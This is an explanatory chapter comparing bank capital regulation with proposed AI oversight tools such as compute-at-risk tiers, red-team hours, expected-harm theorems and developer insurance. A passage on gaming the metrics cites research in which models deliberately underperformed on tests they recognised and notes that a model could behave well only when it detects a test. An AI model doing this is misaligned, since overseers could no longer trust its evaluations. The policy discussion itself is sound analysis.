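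The score puts the bank in a bucket, and each bucket has its own surcharge. The number of banks in each bucket comes from *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) on the latest official list.

| Score | Surcharge, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |
| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
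| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |

With 350 points, the invented bank has a surcharge of 2 per cent. If its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion, it needs $20 billion of capital on top of the $70 billion that the ordinary 7 per cent requires. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved into the same bucket in 2025, and its surcharge rose from 1.5 to 2 per cent. A bank that uses up part of its surcharge in a crisis can stay open, but it faces limits on dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the capital.

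American G-SIBs also calculate a second score, and the higher of the two surcharges applies. The second score replaces substitutability with short-term wholesale funding, the kind of borrowing that Northern Rock could no longer get. For the other categories, it multiplies a bank's dollar amounts by fixed numbers instead of comparing them with a global total, so a bank can predict its score without knowing what its rivals will do. JPMorgan's surcharge under the American method was double its Basel surcharge, according to *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed’s G-Sib scoring* (Migliorato, 2025).

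### Why the surcharge rises with the damage

The reasoning behind the surcharge is that a bank whose failure would do more damage should fail less often. Suppose an ordinary bank has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and its failure would cost the rest of the economy $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year. If a giant bank's failure would cost $200 billion, its annual chance of failing must be 0.25 per cent for the expected damage to be the same.

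To turn that into a capital requirement, regulators need to know how much extra capital reduces a bank's chance of failure. Suppose that each extra 1.5 percentage points halves that chance. The giant has to halve its chance twice, so it needs 3 points more than the ordinary bank. A bank that could do eight times the damage would need 4.5 points more. The Federal Reserve estimated this relationship from the past losses of large American banks when it set its surcharges in 2015.

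The method makes large banks safer relative to ordinary ones but does not establish that ordinary banks are safe enough. It also assesses each bank's failure separately, although banks that own the same assets tend to fail together. None of the five categories measures whether a bank's assets overlap with those of other banks. Although the surcharge has a macroprudential purpose, it therefore fits Kress and Zhang's description of post-crisis rules as microprudential regulation made bigger.

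### How banks lower their scores

A surcharge also gives banks a reason to become less systemically important. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* describes the empty top bucket as an incentive against further growth. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, moving into that bucket would raise its capital requirement by $10 billion. The bucket is still empty, as one would expect if the incentive worked, but this is weak evidence because only one bank is in the bucket below. Since 2020, the total assets of the eight American G-SIBs have grown faster than their earlier trend, partly because of the government's response to the pandemic.

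Banks can also lower their surcharges by shrinking for a few days at the end of the year, because the rules take several measures from a single date, 31 December. If the invented bank cuts its complexity share from 3.5 to 2.4 per cent just before that date, its score drops from 350 to 328 and its surcharge from 2 to 1.5 per cent. It then needs $5 billion less capital, and it can rebuild the business in January. Berry, Khan and Rezende, three Federal Reserve economists, found in 2020 that American G-SIBs lowered their surcharges by cutting derivatives in the fourth quarter.

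In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed replacing these year-end figures with averages of daily or monthly values. If the invented bank had its usual share for 11 months and the lower share in December, its average share would be 3.4 per cent and its score 348, so its surcharge would not fall. The proposal would also narrow the bands for the second score, so a small change in a bank's business could no longer move its surcharge by half a percentage point.

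### The proposed cut in American surcharges

Other parts of the proposal would make the surcharge smaller. The Federal Reserve would divide most of the fixed numbers in the second score by 1.2, then lower them each year in line with nominal US GDP growth. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* reports a projected fall in the average surcharge from 2.7 to 2.3 per cent. A fall of that size would reduce the capital required of a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets by $4 billion.

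The Federal Reserve justifies the cut by arguing that the second score rises when banks grow, even if they become no more dangerous. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined second scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18 per cent, while their scores relative to global totals fell by 3 per cent. The Federal Reserve has a point, since American nominal GDP grew by about a third over the same years. But a score relative to other banks is a weak check, because it stays the same if all large banks grow at the same rate.

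The yearly adjustment may matter more than the initial cut. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, includes a projection in which economic growth and the other changes lower scores by 43.4 per cent. But a bank that grew as fast as the economy would keep its score. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* presents the largest banks' case for a deeper cut, which would adjust for all of the economy's 91 per cent growth since 2012.

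The banks disagree about how to count short-term funding. This part of the score is currently short-term funding divided by risk-weighted assets, times 350. A bank with $200 billion of short-term funding and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets scores 70. If it buys riskier assets and its risk-weighted assets rise to $1.25 trillion, its score falls to 56, although it could now lose more in a run. The Federal Reserve would count only the dollar amount of short-term funding. According to *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026), Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley support this change, while JPMorgan and Bank of America have raised concerns.

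These changes were not yet final at the start of December. On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected a vote on the wider capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) gives the date of the vote as 10 December and includes the surcharge in it. Meanwhile, the gap between American and Basel surcharges had become the widest on record, according to Walker (2026, *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*).

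### A surcharge for AI developers

Mehta would create a tier of "systemically important AI institutions", modelled on G-SIBs. It would include developers whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the rest of the AI industry because of their models' capabilities, their share of computing power or the number of systems that depend on them. These developers would face stricter requirements in proportion to their overall footprint. Unlike the Basel Committee, Mehta offers no formula or cut-off for membership, so a regulator would have to defend each designation much as FSOC had to defend MetLife's.

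The formulas in the proposal apply to individual models. The main one, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much harm a model could do across the system if it acted against its developer's intentions:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, on a scale where 1 is the most widely deployed model.

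Mehta works through an imaginary Model X, a research agent that a developer uses internally.

| Factor | Best estimate | Upper estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, training compute | 3 × 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^26 operations | The developer disclosed it |
| A, autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 | It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code by itself |
| R, reach | 0.15 | 0.25 | Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a code pipeline that feeds live products |
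| C × A × R | 3.15 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | |

In the example, the strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25. Model X's best estimates put it below that threshold, but Mehta uses the upper estimates, which put it above, to give companies a reason to disclose more. Mehta attributes the wide range for autonomy to the developer, which only partly disclosed the model's tools. But even if autonomy were settled at 0.70, Model X would stay in the tier, because with reach at 0.25 the product is still 5.25 × 10^25. It would leave the tier if reach were settled at 0.15, even with autonomy at 0.85.

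### Testing hours and robustness

Two other measures can raise the requirements a model must meet. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Each hour is weighted by the testers' independence and their access to the model.

| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
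| An outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government AI institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. The government institute would need 1,030 more hours to make up the difference with its present access, but only 412 with full access, which gives the developer a sensible incentive to grant it. However, the developer's own team could also make up the difference in about 1,370 hours. That is less than a year's work for one employee, a very small cost for a company that spends billions on research.

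The Alignment Robustness Score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. It refuses harmful requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably in long tasks.

Because Model X is in the strictest tier and misses both minimums, Mehta would cut most of its network access and stop it from writing to the code pipeline until an independent audit. The developer could not give it more users or tools in the meantime, and outside experts would have to evaluate it before the restrictions could change. A bank meets its surcharge by holding extra capital, which can absorb a loss from any cause. The controls on Model X make harm less likely but provide no money to cover losses if harm occurs.

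The paper reports no experiments, and every threshold in the example is illustrative. The example shows how the arithmetic would work but provides no evidence that the scores correspond to actual danger.

### Checking the numbers

Because a bank's balance sheet has to balance, an auditor can calculate its capital from its assets and borrowing, and can ask the lenders what the bank owes them. Autonomy scores have no comparable check. If one evaluator gives a score of 0.70 and another gives 0.50, neither can prove the other wrong by arithmetic.

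Mehta concedes this, and adds that AI has no market in which lenders and trading partners continually reprice a company's risk. Mehta also raises the objection that ratios and tiers could give false assurance because they look rigorous. The paper answers that the metrics are a starting point for trials, which could prove them wrong. Bank figures also involve judgement, as the AAA mortgage securities showed in 2008, but a regulator could at least see which securities a bank owned and what it had paid for them.

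Compute is the easiest of the three factors to verify, because the chips and electricity used to train a large model leave records, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reject it as a guide to danger. Compute also caps the result of the formula, since autonomy and reach can never exceed 1. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could not enter the strictest tier even if it were the most autonomous and most widely used model in the world. The word "effective" suggests an adjustment for better training methods, which might help with models like o1-mini, but Mehta does not explain how to make one.

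The other two factors depend on what competitors do. Suppose a rival builds an agent so autonomous that everyone else's autonomy score halves. Model X's upper estimate drops to 0.425 and its Effective Compute-at-Risk to 3.2 × 10^25, so it leaves the strictest tier even though the model hasn't changed and the industry as a whole has become more dangerous. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the frontier, and proposes a separate index to tighten requirements when the whole industry advances quickly. A relative scale is reasonable for deciding which companies deserve the most attention, but a poor basis for deciding how much protection a given model needs.

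Multiplying the factors can also understate the risk from a confined model. A model trained with 10^27 operations and fully autonomous, but confined to a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) with a reach of 0.001, would score only 10^24, one-fiftieth of the threshold. Yet it could become dangerous as soon as an employee connected it to the company's other systems. Mehta would therefore rescore a model whenever its reach changed and set a small minimum for the reach of very capable models. Even small differences in that minimum matter, because this model would be in the strictest tier at 0.05 but not at 0.04.

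### Gaming the metrics

Banks have long had a similar incentive to understate their risks. Supervisors let some large banks use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, and a bank needs less capital if its model produces a lower estimate of risk. In response, the Basel Committee agreed an output floor in 2017, which Mehta mistakenly calls a cap. Under this floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets can be no lower than 72.5 per cent of the amount calculated with the standardised approach, which uses a common set of risk weights.

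Suppose the standardised approach gives a bank risk-weighted assets of $100 billion and its own model gives $50 billion.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital required at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach | $100 billion | $7.0 billion |
| The bank's own model | $50 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Own model with the output floor | $72.5 billion | $5.1 billion |

The floor limits what the bank can gain from a favourable model, but the bank still needs 27.5 per cent less capital than under the standardised approach.

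Mehta's equivalent is a set of standard tables for autonomy and reach, written so that any trained evaluator would reach the same score. A company would publish both its own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could check them, with penalties for serious misreporting. Suppose a developer rates Model X at 0.5 for autonomy and 0.1 for reach, while the tables give 0.8 and 0.2. The developer's score would be 1.5 × 10^25 and the standard score 4.8 × 10^25, a difference the developer would struggle to justify.

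The tables would be much harder to write than bank risk weights, which can draw on long records of loan defaults. Developers could also design around them. If an agent gets a lower autonomy score when a person has to approve its code, a company could assign an employee to approve everything without reading it. Developers could also copy the banks' year-end trick by disconnecting a model from other systems on the day of the assessment. Mehta's plan to rescore models when their reach changes, and to use data from a period instead of a single date, should make that less useful.

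The robustness score may be the easiest to game, because it comes from a standing set of tests. A developer could train its model on similar tests until it passed, without making it any safer in other situations. Mehta also cites research in which models deliberately did worse on tests that they recognised as tests. A model with that ability could instead get a high score by behaving well whenever it noticed a test.

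Even with honest and accurate scores, an AI regulator would not know how much network isolation or an extra audit reduces the chance of failure. Bank regulators have a comparable number, and an AI regulator would need one to make a model that could do four times the damage fail a quarter as often. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team stages an incident, such as the theft of a model, and another responds. These could measure how quickly people contain a failure, but would provide little evidence of how often failures happen.

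## Capital, emergency lending and orderly failure

Surcharges and safety tests are meant to make failures less common, but financial regulators also prepare for the failures that happen anyway. Capital absorbs a bank's losses, a central bank can lend to a sound bank that has run out of cash, and a resolution plan lets a large bank fail while its customers go on making payments. An AI regulator would want similar tools for a model that goes wrong after thousands of organisations have come to depend on it. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the most important of these tools, capital, has no equivalent in AI.

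### How finance deals with a failing bank

A solvent bank can still run out of cash. Suppose a bank has $95 billion of sound loans and $5 billion of cash, and owes its depositors $90 billion. They withdraw $20 billion in a week. The bank needs another $15 billion at once, and if buyers will pay only 60 cents on the dollar, it has to sell $25 billion of loans to raise it. It loses $10 billion on the sale, which is all its capital.

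A central bank can prevent this by lending the bank $15 billion until the panic passes. It always has the money because it creates the currency it lends. The classic rule, from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, is to lend freely to sound firms, against good collateral and at a high interest rate. The collateral protects the central bank, and the high rate discourages banks from relying on its help. The rule is hard to follow in a crisis because nobody agrees on what a bank's loans are worth, and therefore on whether the bank is sound. Emergency lending can also frighten depositors, as it did at Northern Rock, where they began queuing to withdraw their savings when they learned that the Bank of England had agreed to lend to it.

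Lending cannot save a bank whose loans have gone bad, so regulators make large banks write resolution plans, often called living wills, which explain how the authorities could take over the bank and keep its essential services running. In a takeover, the authorities wipe out the shareholders and turn the bank's long-term debt into new shares. In the example below, a different bank loses $10 billion.

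| $ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Deposits | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Long-term debt | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Capital | 6 | −4 | 8 |

The depositors lose nothing. The investors who lent the bank $12 billion now own its shares instead of its debt, and the bank can open on Monday with $8 billion of capital. Global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) have to keep enough debt that can be converted into shares to make this process possible.

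Swiss authorities had such a plan for Credit Suisse, a G-SIB, when it collapsed in March 2023. They feared that using it would set off a wider crisis, so they instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by public guarantees, which left the plan untested.

### Expected loss and expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee begin their comparison of AI and banking with the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan. It multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan the bank would lose and by the amount the borrower would owe. Their version for an AI agent multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. The example below uses invented figures for an agent that can corrupt customer records.

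| Loan | | AI agent | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | 2% | Probability of a harmful action | 9.5% |
| Share of the loan lost | 40% | Harm per record, after repairs | $14 |
| Amount owed | $1 million | Records within reach | 10,000 |
| Expected loss | $8,000 | Expected harm | $13,300 |

The 9.5 per cent figure assumes that an agent has a 0.0001 chance of doing harm at each step. Its chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is then 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or 90.5 per cent. Over 2,000 steps, the probability of harm rises to 18.1 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee describe this growth as more than proportional, but under their formula, doubling the steps slightly less than doubles the risk. The probability of harm still rises the longer an agent works without a check.

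The $14 is what remains of an original harm of $50 per record. Monitoring has a 0.9 chance of detecting the damage in time, and engineers then have a 0.8 chance of repairing it. Together these remove 72 per cent of the expected harm (0.9 times 0.8). If the agent publishes the records instead of corrupting them, the chance of repair is zero, so even perfect detection would remove none of the harm, and the expected harm goes back up to about $47,600.

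Multiplying averages can also understate the expected loss, because an attack on an agent can worsen all three factors at once by making harmful actions more likely, hiding them from monitors and giving the agent access to more systems. Nagaraj and Lee simulated customer-service agents that came under attack in 3 per cent of sessions. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average in the simulation was $1,775. Sessions under attack made up 98 per cent of the worst 1 per cent.

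### The argument that AI has no capital

Capital works because a dollar of it offsets a dollar of loss, whatever caused the loss. Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why AI has no equivalent.

Bank losses are all in money, so a single sum can cover both bad mortgages and bad trades. An agent, however, might leak a password, pay the wrong person and break a privacy rule in the same session. To cover all of this with one number, someone has to decide how many dollars a leaked password is worth. Nagaraj and Lee object that this only hides a value judgement inside the calculation. It does hide one, but this is the weakest of their reasons, because courts and insurers make such judgements every day and a regulator could publish its own.

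An AI company also cannot add up its safeguards as a bank adds up its capital. A bank that raises another $1 million of capital can bear another $1 million of losses. An AI company's safeguards include human review, rollback (undoing what an agent has done) and limits on what agents may access. Spare reviewers cannot make up for missing backups, and each addition to a safeguard tends to achieve less than the last. If two reviewers each independently catch 90 per cent of harmful actions, the first stops 90 out of 100 and the second stops 9 more. In the simulation, an extra unit of review cut the loss in a 1-in-100 session by $4,056 when the company had almost no review, and by $589 when it already had plenty. These differences make it harder, though not impossible, to work out how much protection a company needs. The "buffers" that Mehta would require of AI developers, such as network isolation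 and extra audits, are safeguards of this kind.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. A bank that loses $1 million on a loan can replace the money from another source. If a hospital's agent publishes patients' records, the hospital can compensate the patients, but it cannot make the records secret again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a reserve is no use against such harm, and that companies must make the harmful action impossible beforehand.

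Bank capital cannot undo every harm either, such as job losses in a recession. It protects the public by absorbing losses before they reach depositors and borrowers. An AI developer's money is usually spent only after somebody else has been hurt, which is a reason to doubt the comparison with capital even for harms with a clear price.

### The two theorems about irreversible harm

Theorem 1.6 in Nagaraj and Lee's paper quantifies the argument about irreversibility. In their example, a company will accept an average loss of at most $2,500 in the worst 1 per cent of sessions. But under the worst attack it considers, 0.59 per cent of sessions end in a catastrophe costing at least $50,000, such as a payment that nobody can reverse. The theorem assumes that neither review nor rollback affects these catastrophes.

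Suppose review and rollback eliminate every other loss. Out of every 100 sessions in the worst 1 per cent, 59 still contain a catastrophe, so the average loss in those sessions is at least 59 per cent of $50,000, or $29,500. That is almost 12 times the company's limit, and no amount of spending on review or rollback will reduce it. In general, the minimum is θp/(1 − τ), where θ is the least a catastrophe can cost, p is its probability and 1 − τ is the share of sessions that count as the worst. (If catastrophes are more common than that share, the minimum is simply θ.)

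A company can do this calculation before it builds the agent. If the answer exceeds its limit, the company has to limit the agent's ability to cause the catastrophe, for instance by removing its permission to make large payments. In the example, the cheapest solution is to block about 99 per cent of catastrophic actions in advance, even though a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review.

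Theorem 2.11 applies the same reasoning to a large fleet of agents that can suffer a common shock. Expected shortfall per agent approaches

θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c)p/(1 − τ)

Here θ is the cost of an irreversible action. An exposed agent takes that action with probability φ₀ if there is no shock and φ if there is one. The probability of a shock is p, the share of agents exposed to it is g, and the share of the added risk that prevention removes is c. The table uses the paper's illustrative values: θ = 100, φ₀ = 1 per cent, φ = 50 per cent, p = 3 per cent, and the worst 5 per cent of cases.

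| Share of agents exposed | Share of added risk prevented | Expected shortfall per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 30.4 |
| 50% | 0% | 15.7 |
| 100% | 50% | 15.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 8.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The company can change these figures only by preventing the action or exposing fewer agents to the shock, and the two work equally well. Adding more agents or detecting the action afterwards does not change the figures.

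Nagaraj and Lee later qualify this, because agents that talk to each other can spread the exposure. If 10 per cent of agents are exposed at first, and each exposed agent persuades two others on average in the early stages, about 83 per cent of the fleet ends up exposed. Cutting the initial share to 1 per cent only lowers the final share to 80 per cent, so the company would do better to limit which agents can message each other.

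### Can review stop the action in time?

Both theorems depend on the assumption that review comes too late to stop a catastrophe. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, but in the simulation earlier in the same chapter they assume that a reviewer who looks at a harmful action blocks it 90 per cent of the time, even if it is catastrophic. If review can stop some catastrophes, the minimum loss in Theorem 1.6 shrinks in proportion.

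| Catastrophes that review stops | Minimum average loss in the worst 1% of sessions |
|---|---|
| 0% | $29,500 |
| 50% | $14,750 |
| 90% | $2,950 |
| 95% | $1,475 |

At 95 per cent, the minimum is below the company's limit of $2,500, so the theorem no longer proves that prevention is necessary. But this is only a minimum, and many catastrophes in the simulation cost far more than $50,000. Review would have to stop more than 98 per cent of catastrophes that large. Even a small failure rate matters when agents do a lot of work. At its best, review in the simulation let through a catastrophe in 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, or 660 a year for a company with a million sessions a year.

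The assumption holds when an action takes effect immediately and the check comes afterwards. For example, nobody can recall a confidential file once an agent has emailed it to a stranger. The assumption fails when something delays the action, such as a bank that holds large transfers for an hour or a pharmacist who has to approve a prescription.

Nagaraj and Lee count such delays and confirmation steps as prevention, because they change what the agent can do by itself. Almost any check that reliably works in time then counts as prevention, so the claim that only prevention works is close to true by definition. The advice is still good. Trading firms, for example, cap the size of an order before it reaches the exchange, because they cannot undo a trade once another firm has accepted it.

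Detection is also more useful than the theorems imply when harm affects one person after another. Suppose a faulty model wrongly sends home five emergency patients a day. The hospital may be unable to undo the harm to any of them, but if it notices the fault after two days instead of 60, the model harms 10 patients instead of 300. The theorems apply much better to a single disaster, such as a leaked file, than to a long series of mistakes.

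### Insurance and reserves

A developer can at least set aside a reserve or buy insurance to pay for harm that money can compensate. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether insurance could also make the harm less likely. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care when someone else will pay for its accidents. Insurers can counteract this by charging risky customers more, making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting them and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Trout finds that this has worked in some industries and failed in others, where insurers underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply only superficially.

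Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Those people can't put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy an unsafe product, as customers can. Existing policies mostly leave these catastrophes out. They probably cover common problems such as a chatbot's false statements, but they exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each claim.

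Trout estimates that the most insurance cover any company can buy is about $20 billion. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid a bill of that size themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more money from their investors, and smaller developers would probably have gone bankrupt. Developers' finances could change quickly. When Trout wrote, Anthropic was not yet profitable, but its revenue of about $2 billion a year was growing fast.

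A legal duty to insure would affect small developers most. Suppose an accident has a 1 per cent chance each year and would cause $20 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $200 million a year. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the law made it buy full cover, a fair premium would be $200 million a year, and the company would gain from any precaution that cost less than it saved in premiums. A company worth $1 trillion already faces the full expected loss of $200 million. Trout agrees that insurance would do little to correct this problem at the richest developers, but argues that it could counter other problems, such as overconfidence and the race for customers.

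Trout favours a duty to insure against catastrophes only. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, owned by the companies it insures, so each developer would have a reason to watch the others. Developers could not use a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the risk would stay within the same company.

Insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times, and a mutual with five members cannot count on that if their models share a weakness. The mutual would also need time to build up money. If each member paid $400 million a year, it would need ten years to collect $20 billion, and it would have only $4 billion if an accident happened at the end of the second year. AIG got into trouble in 2008 after selling protection against losses that came all at once, and an AI insurer could get into trouble the same way. For risks too large for any private insurer,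 Trout suggests that the government could provide the cover and charge developers according to their risk, which would work like a tax on risk.

### Keeping services running without the model

If a hospital's model for sorting patients goes down, the hospital needs another way to sort them, which compensation does not provide. What would help depends on why the model is unavailable. In an outage, the model is as good as before but nobody can reach it, much like a sound bank that has run out of cash. Spare computing power elsewhere could restore access. If the model itself is faulty, restoring access would only do more harm.

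No institution can create computing power on demand, as a central bank can create money. If a provider with 40 per cent of the market goes down, the remaining providers have to handle two-thirds more work than usual, and they cannot build new data centres in time. A government could pay them to keep capacity in reserve, which would be expensive, or decide in advance which users get priority.

A developer may be able to replace a faulty model with an earlier version. This is quick, but it helps only if the fault is new and the earlier version is still available. Otherwise the developer has to withdraw the model. Mehta proposes that expert groups prepare emergency instructions for steps such as cutting a model off from the network and revoking its access to other systems. This is sensible for the internal models the proposal covers, because few outsiders depend on them directly. But if 2,000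 hospitals rely on a model, cutting it off causes the outage they fear.

A withdrawal plan for such a model would have to list its urgent uses, with a substitute for each and the time needed to switch. The hospitals would also have to practise switching, because a substitute that seems adequate in the plan may be slower or need different data. Withdrawals can be difficult even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but users complained, and within days it restored the older model for paying users.

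A bank's living will is meant to keep the bank's services running under new owners, so it is a useful guide to the bankruptcy of an AI developer whose model works well, but a poor one to withdrawing a faulty model. In a bankruptcy, an administrator could wipe out the shareholders, keep the servers running and look for a buyer. The administrator would need cash for electricity and cloud services from the first day, and would have to persuade the staff to stay. As Trout points out, much of the value of an AI start-up is in its employees' knowledge, and California does not enforce contracts that stop them from joining a competitor.

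Some developers have also promised to stop before harm occurs. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026, partly because it saw little benefit in stopping alone. A pause could prevent irreversible harm, which a reserve could not. But while a bank cannot lower its own capital requirement when its competitors are growing faster, a developer can rewrite a voluntary promise, and is most likely to do so when keeping it would hurt its business.

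### Bailouts and the argument over OpenAI

Like a bank, an AI developer might take larger risks if it expected the government to rescue it. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting public help "charity hazard", and considers whether AI developers may have become too big to fail.

The issue became public in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the debt that pays for its data centres. Friar soon withdrew the word, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and argued that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

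Critics were not reassured. The People United's campaign letter, *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, points out that OpenAI has also asked the White House for tax credits and loans, and that Sacks has said the country "can't afford to go backwards" on AI. Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a rescue. The campaign continued into late 2026, when the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* asked Democrats to reject a publicly funded bailout under any circumstances.

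OpenAI considered giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026). Altman presented this as a way to share the benefits of AI. The stake would give taxpayers part of any profit, but it would also give the government an investment to protect.

These arguments are about a developer's debts. A company that expects a rescue may borrow too much for data centres without making its models any less safe. Moral hazard over safety arises mainly because a developer can cause more damage than it could ever pay for, and a ban on bailouts would not change that.

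A promise never to rescue a company can also be hard to keep in a crisis. In September 2008 the US government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt and rescued AIG the next day. Sacks's argument is convincing if a failed developer's customers can move to its competitors, but much less so if the developer's model runs essential services and the competitors have no spare computing power. The government would then have to choose between rescuing the company and letting the services stop, unless there was already a plan to keep them running without the company's owners.

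## Requirements that tighten in booms

A capital requirement that never changes can make a credit boom bigger and the recession after it deeper. Suppose a bank has capital of 7 and must keep capital of at least 7 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. If its loans have an average risk weight of 100 per cent, it can lend 100. In a boom few borrowers default, and the bank adds 1 of profit to its capital. Its loans also look safer, so the average weight in its risk model falls to 90 per cent, and it can now lend 127. Then a recession causes losses of 2 and pushes the weight back up to 100 per cent. The bank can now lend only 86, so it has to cut its lending by about a third just when businesses most need loans.

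The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra requirement that regulators raise in a boom and remove in a downturn. It is the main capital tool for what Borio called the time dimension of systemic risk.

### From the credit gap to the buffer

Regulators divide the total debt of households and businesses by GDP. The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between this ratio and its long-term trend. The Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* gives the standard formula for turning this gap into a buffer. The buffer is zero for gaps of up to 2 percentage points and 2.5 per cent for a gap of 10. In between, it is 0.3125 times the gap, minus 0.625. For gaps over 10 points, regulators may set the buffer above 2.5 per cent.

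If credit is 156 per cent of GDP and the trend is 150 per cent, the gap is 6 points. The buffer is then 0.3125 × 6 − 0.625, or 1.25 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The table shows how this would affect the bank above, assuming the same profits and losses.

| | Capital | Average risk weight | Most it can lend at a fixed 7% | Most it can lend with a 1.25% buffer in the boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
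| Normal year | 7 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Boom | 8 | 90% | 127 | 108 |
| Recession | 6 | 100% | 86 | 86 |

With the buffer, the bank has to cut its lending by a fifth instead of a third. The Basel Committee's main aim for the buffer is to help banks keep lending in a crisis, and it regards any slowing of the boom as a side benefit.

Regulators have to take the formula into account, but they also look at other evidence and set the rate themselves. They usually give banks up to a year's notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect at once.

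### How regulators have used the buffer

Countries phased the buffer in from 2016, and it took full effect in January 2019, according to the BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) compared the rules in 33 countries and found that many countries released their buffers during the Covid-19 crisis, the first time regulators had used the tool widely in a downturn. The Bank of England, for example, cut its buffer rate from 1 per cent to zero in March 2020.

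The pandemic was unrelated to any credit boom, and a country whose buffer was already at zero had nothing to release. Some regulators now keep the buffer above zero even in ordinary times. The Basel Committee reviewed this practice in a report, which A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024) summarises.

The credit gap can also mislead. In a developing economy, credit may grow faster than GDP for years simply because more people are getting bank accounts and mortgages. The gap can widen in a recession without any new lending. If credit is 120 per cent of GDP, the trend is 118 per cent and GDP falls by 5 per cent, the ratio jumps to 126 per cent. The formula would then raise the buffer from zero to almost 2 per cent at the wrong time. The Bundesbank avoids this by keeping the previous quarter's figure when real GDP is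 lower than a year earlier.

In *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) accept many of the criticisms, including some about emerging economies, but still defend the gap as a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises. That is a good reason to start with the gap, but it helps little in a country where the gap gives false alarms. Döme and Sigmund found in *From Official Guidelines to Practice* that European regulators do not follow the formula when they set their rates.

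### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta wants safety requirements for AI developers to tighten when the whole industry is advancing quickly and relax when it slows down. A Capability Surge Index would signal when to adjust them. Its main input is how fast the combined Effective Compute-at-Risk of the leading models at systemically important developers has been rising. Two other inputs would react faster: whether models have crossed preset dangerous-capability thresholds, and how quickly scores are rising on standard tests of agents.

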